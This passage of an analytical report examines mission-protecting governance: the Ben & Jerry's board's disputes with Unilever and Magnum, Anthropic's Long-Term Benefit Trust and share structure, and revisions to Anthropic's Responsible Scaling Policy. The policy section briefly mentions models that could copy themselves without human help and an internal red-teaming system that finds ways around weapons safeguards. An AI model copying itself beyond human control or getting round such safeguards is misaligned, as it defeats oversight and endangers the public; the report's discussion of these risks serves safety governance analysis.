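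The peace probably lasted because neither side had to give up much. A climate-themed flavor suited an activist brand and might sell well, and one factory mattered little to a company as large as Unilever. The first independent directors had also served on the board before the sale, so they knew what each side had expected from the agreement. None of this tested whether Unilever would obey the board when a decision was expensive.

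### The Israeli license

Since the late 1980s, the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Activists began pressing the board to stop those sales around 2014, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the territories was "inconsistent with our values" and that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that statement against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, and Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's could therefore leave the territories only by leaving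 Israel.

More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total for all the states at almost $1 billion. Unilever also faced lawsuits and criticism from US senators. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys stakes in struggling companies and presses for changes, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined the company's board in July 2022.

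In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names to settle a lawsuit he had brought. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, whereas his old license had only six months left.

### Lawsuits and a change of owner

The independent directors sued Unilever that July to block the transfer. According to the complaint, quoted in Fortune (2022), Cohen and Greenfield had "insisted on the inclusion of explicit language" to protect the brand. The directors had a serious argument, since the agreement let them block trademark licenses, but they settled in December before any court ruled on it. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds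 or the farmers who grow them.

The settlement soon caused new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and four statements about Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), they argued that Unilever was not neutral on other conflicts, most notably Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They later added that Unilever had stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because the post named him. Unilever denies censoring Ben and Jerry's.

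In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had started at Ben & Jerry's as a tour guide more than 30 years earlier. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, Unilever had criticized him in a performance review for giving in to the board, and it gave the directors four days to respond to his removal. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports that Unilever presented his departure as part of a wider restructuring and has also said that he resigned voluntarily. Even if the directors are right about Unilever's motives, the agreement required the company to consult them but not to get their consent.

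Greenfield left that September after 47 years with the brand. He said Unilever had stifled the brand's independence to speak on social issues (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'*).

On December 6, 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept a stake of just under 20 percent. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this at least partly to protect itself from the directors. But Unilever separated all its ice cream brands, including several without an independent board, so it must have had other reasons too.

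### The dispute over the board's seats

Within days Magnum set a nine-year term limit for directors that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. Six of the board's eight members had left by late January, and the other two had links to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

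FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's board pushes back against Magnum's removal of chair and directors* reports that Magnum said it wanted to "align principles and policies" across its business. Term limits are a sensible rule for a board that chooses its own members, and Mittal had served since 2008. But the agreement sets no term limits for independent directors, and it bars the owner from removing them unless a majority requests it. The directors argue that Magnum cannot avoid this ban by calling a removal a disqualification. They also accuse it of blocking the appointment of Chris Miller, a former Ben & Jerry's executive, days after Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news". *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026) reports that Magnum maintains its changes fit the merger agreement.

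On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. The decision depended on who could sue, not on whether Unilever had silenced the company. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, because the agreement "outlined exhaustively" what the board could do and did not mention lawsuits in the company's name (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)). The directors may still challenge the eligibility rules and pursue the missing settlement payments on their own behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

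Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. The company chose them, although the agreement gives that choice to the existing independent directors, none of whom remained. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the appointments were improper. A company spokesperson replied that they gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement". The new directors may be as committed to the mission as the old ones, but they have seen what happened to directors who defied the owner.

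Ben & Jerry's also announced that it intended to replace its foundation, which had received more than $68 million over 24 years. Unilever had cut off the foundation's funding in June 2025, saying that the trustees resisted basic oversight. The trustees say that an audit found no wrongdoing. They plan to suspend the foundation's operations at the end of 2026 unless they win in court, according to FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations amid Magnum Ice Cream Company dispute*. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) quotes Magnum as saying it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

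In March 2026 Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, accusing it of trying to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September Magnum alleged she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair. No court appears to have decided whether either side's accusations are true.

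### What the contract protected and what it could not

The contract kept a self-perpetuating board in place for 25 years. For more than four of those years, the directors were in open conflict with the company's sole shareholder, which could have quickly dismissed them without the contract. They used their position to defend a factory, product standards and ongoing donations, and in 2022 they had enough leverage to obtain a settlement.

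But the agreement left Unilever in charge of the money, the staff and the chief executive. The independent board could approve a donation or a statement, but Unilever could refuse to fund or publish it.

The directors' second difficulty was enforcement. On Castel's reading, only people appointed by the owner can sue for Ben & Jerry's, even if the owner is the one violating its rights. The directors had argued that this would make their powers depend on Unilever policing itself. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, but he applied the limits. A founder who wants a similar board should give it an express right to sue and its own money for lawyers, and require its consent to any bylaw change. OpenAI's 2025 promises are better protected in this respect, because state attorneys general can enforce them.

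Successors may also not know what their predecessors promised. Peter ter Kulve took over Unilever's ice cream business in 2024 and now runs Magnum. When Mittal raised the almond payments, which Unilever had agreed to only in August 2023, ter Kulve replied that he had "not been briefed on this yet".

### Fried and Reiter's theory of mission guardians

Critics usually say that mission guardians do too little because investors, founders and employees wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can replace ordinary directors who lose their money, but they cannot replace a self-appointed guardian. A company also cannot easily reward guardians for good results, because progress toward an open-ended mission cannot be measured the way profit can. Guardians may therefore take large risks with other people's money for a mission that only they interpret.

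Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own purpose. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors cost Unilever money and Zinger ended up with permanent rights. They see a second case in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. They predict that few companies will choose such guardians again unless shareholders can dismiss them.

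Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission sharply opposed to profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They reasonably leave out Hershey and Patagonia, whose guardians have no such conflict with investors. But only two of the three had guardians whom investors could not dismiss. Both had a crisis, though Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without a public one. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians elsewhere might work well for long periods or indefinitely. Their evidence shows that a severe failure can happen, but two cases are too few to show how likely it is.

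Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the 2021 announcement, roughly 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week. Fried and Reiter mention the results without estimating how much of the fall they caused, and one news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity costs. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, which is even harder to interpret because other events in that period could have contributed, including Unilever's failed bid for the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business in early 2022. The pension funds' sales are much easier to link to the boycott, but they came to less than 1 percent of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. The directors clearly caused Unilever expense and trouble, though perhaps far less than the reported losses suggest.

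Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. That is a reason to check the analysis's more contestable judgments, though it does not make them wrong. One such judgment is that the directors' decision fell outside the company's mission. Fried and Reiter point out that Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel since the 1980s and agreed in 2000 to help Unilever sell it there. This history is good evidence about the "historical social mission", but it is less useful against the board's separate power over trademark licenses, which depended on what the directors reasonably thought would damage the brand.

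The board's supporters blame Unilever and Magnum for what went wrong. Zinger's license would have expired in 2022 if Unilever had not given him permanent rights, which the directors consider a breach of contract. If they are right, the mission failed partly because an owner broke its promise. Fried and Reiter suggest instead that the directors misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding, and both accounts could be true. A guardian has to plan for an owner that may break the contract, because a court may take years to provide a remedy or may never provide one.

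Removing the guardians of a company's mission can also cost investors money. Whitney Nguyen of the investment firm NorthStar said Magnum had dismantled the social mission, "which, for us as investors, is the brand equity", according to Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026). Cohen is organizing a boycott and wants Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who support its original mission. Magnum says the brand is thriving.

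There is little evidence so far on the prediction about failsafes. Gioino notes that the companies Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI have no guardian. This is consistent with founders having become wary of guardians, but it does not show that they would accept one with a failsafe.

Ben & Jerry's is also a poor model for how a failsafe would work at a listed company, where many separate investors would have to agree to use it. Unilever owned every share of Ben & Jerry's, so a failsafe would have let it dismiss the independent directors at any time after the sale, without needing other investors to agree. Cohen and Greenfield would have had little reason to accept that in 2000, because the permanent board distinguished Unilever's offer from the others.

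## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a majority of the directors can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had less power, because Unilever only had to consult them about the chief executive. The trustees own no Anthropic stock and choose their own successors. It is hard to predict how they would behave in a serious dispute with management, because none has become public.

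When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a bare majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders, who have a great deal of money at stake, now share control with trustees who have none.

### How one share elects a majority

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company, while raising money from investors, amended its certificate of incorporation to create a special class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone. The Trust had 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into the single share it has now.

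The share has no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder business. Its main power is to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Trust did not start with a majority. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, and that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone other than the trustees gives that approval, the Trust can be sure of filling only three seats by itself.

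The Trust is also entitled to advance notice of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the certificate in force before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The right to notice does not let trustees veto a transfer. They would have to persuade the Trust's directors to stop it, or replace them with others who would. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. This is true at least when four directors vote together as the trustees want, but a director elected by the Trust has the same legal duties as any other and may disagree with the trustees.

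Those duties are looser than the ones OpenAI accepted in 2025. Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against profit and other interests even on questions of safety, and the Trust's stated job is to help ensure that they do this responsibly. Suppose a new model would probably earn billions but had a small chance of causing serious harm. Anthropic's directors could consider the revenue when deciding whether to release it, whereas OpenAI's directors would break their promise to California by doing so. If Anthropic's directors decided to release the model, trustees who accepted that decision might be doing their job.

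The Trust gets no share of the profits, so it has no financial reason to approve a profitable release, whereas the Hershey Trust needs dividends to run its school. But without income, Anthropic's trustees would need someone else, probably Anthropic, to pay for researchers or lawyers, while the OpenAI Foundation is rich enough to hire its own experts to check OpenAI's work.

Few parties could sue the trustees for neglecting their job. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Stockholders have much more reason to sue trustees for doing too much for the mission than for doing too little. Anthropic is not a charity, so attorneys general do not have the supervisory role they have at OpenAI.

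### The trustees and the directors they chose

Trustees serve one-year terms, which the Trust can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Management has some say in the choice. In July 2026 Anthropic said the trustees choose their colleagues "in consultation with the company", and Zinner reports that the trustees must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

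Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL. She therefore learns in advance who may join the board, which oversees management.

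Anthropic and the press have named five current trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who works in global health
- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
- Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment in October 2026 Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

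But one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, according to Zinner, so one of these people may have left or not yet started.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the five trustees is known mainly for AI safety research, though Anthropic lists such expertise first among the backgrounds it wants trustees to have. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who did have that expertise, left in April 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The criticism matters because trustees may have to judge whether managers are right that a model is safe, and they may not know enough to tell, as Weiss argues about outsiders in general. Trustees without technical training could still do this well if they had independent experts to ask.

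The Trust's directors also come from outside AI research. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drugmaker Novartis. loops infers from who elected the other directors that the third is Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan and Liddell are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee.

A fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7. It is unclear whether it has done so since. His departure left the Trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats, so for at least four months the Trust lacked the majority it had a right to. The other three seats belonged to chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The certificate let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict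 of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not.

Nothing suggests that such a vote took place, and a careful search for a director can take months. But trustees who expected a confrontation with management would probably have filled the seat sooner. The Trust has been slow before. After two of its original trustees left in December 2023 and April 2024, critics complained that it had replaced neither.

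### The founders' share

Before the listing, journalists reported that Anthropic would give its founders supervoting shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2 percent. Anthropic achieved the same result with one Class F share, which belongs to a company whose only members are the seven founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the general vote however many other shares exist, whereas ordinary supervoting shares lose influence when founders sell some of them or the company issues new stock.

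Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
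| T | The Trust | Elects four directors | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not. If every Class A shareholder voted to replace those three and the founders' company voted to keep them, the Class A shareholders would lose by 50.1 percent to 49.9. Even if they won, the Trust's four directors would outnumber their three.

The public has little influence even within Class A. Anthropic announced an offering of 1.127 billion shares, some of them sold by existing shareholders. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gives, those shares were about 6 percent of the company and probably carried 4 or 5 percent of the general vote.

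This largely removes the takeover threat that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys a company to start a harmful but profitable activity. A bidder could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still not be able to elect a director. The arrangement also protects Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The Trust's directors could refuse to propose giving up that status, and the founders could vote such a proposal down. But if the board and the founders both wanted the change, other shareholders probably could not stop them.

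The founders will eventually lose their majority. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for a time when most of its founders are "out of the picture" and the Class F share is gone, so one founder's death or departure seems to leave the share's voting power intact. When enough founders have gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three remaining directors without the founders' company. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, and about a third of its seats will come up for election each year. Most large US companies have abandoned such staggered terms because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. At Anthropic, shareholders might need three annual elections to replace the three directors they choose. The Trust could still remove its own directors, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once the Class F share is gone.

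### Partners without votes

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner, but neither can vote on general matters. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares. While the founders' share exists, a sale only divides the other 49.9 percent of the vote among more people. After the founders' share lapses, whoever has bought those shares could have a large say in who fills the three general seats.

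Suppliers have more immediate influence through their contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during the contract's "Breach Period". Google's funding also comes with conditions, which can include revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of that funding was still available after the listing.

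If the Trust's directors delayed a major model for six months and revenue fell short of the contract's targets, Anthropic might lose access to some of Google's money just when it needed it. Outsiders cannot work out how long a delay would need to be to have this effect, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contract it published. Zinner points out that such rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

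The listing gave Anthropic some protection against this kind of pressure. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sales, more than the $70.7 billion of its commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. A partner could not endanger Anthropic within days by withholding funding, but it might by withholding computers, as Microsoft could have done to OpenAI in 2023.

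### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic built a failsafe into the Trust from the start. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lists three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one without the stockholders, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
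- A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The route through the directors should have closed in February 2026. The stockholders' route was the failsafe, and the majority it required was due to rise over time. Anthropic reasoned that it would learn from experience, and that a firm commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

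The exact percentages are less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated fact check, lists two ways the Trust could be changed before November 2025. One required 75 percent of certain voting stock. The other required majorities of both the founders' stock and investors' preferred stock, so the founders and a group of early investors may have been able to change the Trust with much less than 75 percent of the votes.

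If loops reads the certificate correctly, it no longer contained the failsafe by September 2026. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. In the analysis, loops concluded that any provision for bypassing the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. This power probably explains why Anthropic created Class E shares, which give employees votes on a few matters but no money. According to Rijo, employees lose these shares if they go to work for a rival. If the founders and employees' joint power is the only failsafe left, Gioino's headline about a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto" is wrong about who holds the veto. Anthropic explained the original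 failsafe as a protection for stockholders in general, but the new one would belong to insiders.

The founders' position matters under any failsafe that counts the general vote. Suppose, for illustration, that overruling the Trust took 85 percent of that vote.

- **While the Class F share exists.** Outside investors could never reach 85 percent without the founders, because all Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent. The founders' company would need another 34.9 percent, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes.
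- **After the share lapses.** Only Class A would count. If each founder still owned 2 percent of the company, and Amazon and Google's 28 percent still had no votes, the seven founders would have at least 19 percent of the votes. This would be enough to block the change.
- **After four founders sell.** The other three would have about 8 percent, which would not be enough. Outside investors could then overrule the Trust if nearly all of them agreed.

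The founders may also control more votes than their own shares carry. Rijo reports that two charities gave Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

Letting founders and employees overrule the Trust creates a conflict of interest. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2 percent stake is worth $30 billion, and many employees also own stock. Such employees are the superstakeholders that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about. If directors chosen by the trustees delayed a valuable product, the people who could overrule them would include those who would lose the most money.

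There is also a reasonable case for this kind of failsafe. The founders created the Trust although they could have kept its powers for themselves, and Anthropic's employees know more about its models than the trustees or the public. Trustees can also make mistakes, and Fried and Reiter warn that guardians nobody can dismiss may do great damage. Giving the failsafe to insiders protects the mission from outsiders who care only about profit, but this works only if the insiders care about more than profit.

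### The Trust's record and Anthropic's answers

The trustees have appointed directors, and they advise the board and managers on decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. Their influence beyond these appointments is hard to see. There appears to be no public example of the trustees overruling management, whether on a release, a contract or a change to Anthropic's safety framework.

This may mean that the trustees are weak, that they agree with managers who share their concerns, or that they settle disagreements in private. The lack of evidence is not very informative. The public learned of the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested largely because its chair testified in court. Anthropic's trustees could have made similar requests without anyone outside the company finding out.

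Some trustees also help the company with its work. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic announced that he would contribute to its economic research. This should help him understand the business, though he may find it harder to confront managers after working with them. The trustees are paid for their time but hold no equity, so they have much less to lose by objecting than OpenAI's employees had in 2023.

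Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. On October 7, 2026, loops called on the company to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the Trust could choose. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders with US regulators on October 26. The voting agreement may no longer matter, since such contracts usually end when a private company lists its shares.

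The company also publishes more about its mission than Delaware law requires. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), it measures its progress toward five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. It promises a new report every year, whereas OpenAI does not appear to have published its first. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The company still assesses itself, but the trustees write a closing commentary, which gives them a regular opportunity to disagree in public.

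Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plan. Its listing documents justify the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This may be true of people who left OpenAI and founded a company with a safety mission, but it is no reassurance about their successors, whom the Trust is supposed to restrain. The documents also address the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission gains control of the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but those rules also let them consider profit.

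In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust a "modest experiment". That was fair then, but the company has since sold shares to the public on the basis of a structure that has never been tested, as far as is known.

### If the chief executive left tomorrow

If Dario Amodei resigned, the board would choose his successor. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to make the choice directly, because shareholders do not elect chief executives. With all four of the Trust's seats filled, its directors could make the choice even if the other directors disagreed.

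With one seat still vacant and the board otherwise as it was in October, the result would depend on whether Dario Amodei also resigned as a director. If he did, the Trust's three directors would outnumber the other two. If he stayed, the board could split three to three, with no chief executive to break the tie. The directors would probably look first for an interim chief executive they could all accept. Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board, would be an obvious candidate.

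His departure would not give the Trust more power. Six founders would remain, so their company would presumably keep its 50.1 percent of the vote and could elect another founder to his board seat. He would also keep his own stock. His agreements with the two charities would determine whether he could keep voting their shares.

A dismissal would test the Trust much more severely. Suppose its four directors removed Amodei because they thought he had misled them about a model's safety, and the other founders sided with him. The founders could not reinstate him by replacing directors, because they elect only three. But on Mowshowitz's reading, they could ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust.

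OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023, so they threatened to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could make a similar threat, but they would lose their Class E shares if they joined a rival, so they might do better to stay and vote.

If one of the Trust's directors wavered about dismissing a chief executive, the trustees could replace that director themselves. At OpenAI, when Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about dismissing Sam Altman, his fellow directors could not replace him with someone firmer without a board vote. The trustees could not replace the employees, so they would need evidence ready to show the staff on the day of a chief executive's dismissal. OpenAI's directors never showed the staff Sutskever's memo about Altman.

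## Safety policies a company can rewrite, and the law that enforces them

Anthropic's trustees and founders influence who runs the company, but its rules about when to hold back a dangerous model are in its safety framework, which the board can amend. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. These frameworks contain some of the most specific safety promises AI developers have made, but until 2026 no American law specifically required a company to keep them.

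### The pledge to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The levels were loosely modeled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A level 2 model might give unreliable information about biological weapons. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic would test a model during training each time the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled, and at least every three months. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training it.

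Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI project was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pledge to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

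Employees seem to have taken the pledge seriously. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans to go public, a critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. But Ulysses had ordered his crew not to untie him, while Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

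### How the pledge disappeared

The first changes were small. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. It also widened the emergency exception so that, as Williams and Freund explain, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards, version 2.2 dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

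After these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with the central promise, calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0 removed that language on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a foreign state, which Anthropic had previously committed to for future models. The new version's governance commitments do not include the 2023 promise to keep money available for a pause. Anthropic's spending commitments of roughly $900 billion would also make a long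 pause much harder to afford.

Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic changed the threshold to a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and removed the requirement to give the same explanation when a model crosses it.

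The timing looks bad, but Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new duties. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers do. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by its own assessment, met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

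Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its serious competitors have strong protections and Anthropic has not matched them. Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, and it expects it often won't have enough information to tell.

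Under the policy, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees could therefore advise against dropping the pledge but could not veto the change. Directors elected by the Trust did not have a majority on the board that February. They gained one on April 14, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the trustees' advice.

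### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over how the technology developed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder, defended the change to TIME. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the argument that it makes no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

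Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced version 3.0. The first was that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. The second was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND had judged that the highest level of security against theft was "currently not possible".

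Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force it to stop work. They were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would probably not have kept. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have harmed the company more than publishing a worrying report. They also point out that Anthropic could have made other promises without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing a model above a certain capability.

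This last criticism is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. Competitors' behavior may explain why a company cannot promise to stop for a year, but not why it cannot promise to hire a certain number of safety researchers.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames money, because the policy became looser at each revision as Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. This is weak evidence by itself, since the valuation rose throughout, so any change would have coincided with an increase. SaferAI, a group that rates how developers manage risk, also noticed the loosening and cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0, citing the loss of measurable thresholds. It cut the score again, to 1.7, in October 2025.

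Anthropic made and later withdrew the pledge under the same chief executive, Dario Amodei, so a company can weaken its commitments without changing leaders. People can disagree about whether this is mission drift. Anthropic's founders would say that they changed the means to protect the purpose. A later chief executive who wants to remove another safeguard could make the same argument and cite the founders' example. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years.

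### A pause by choice

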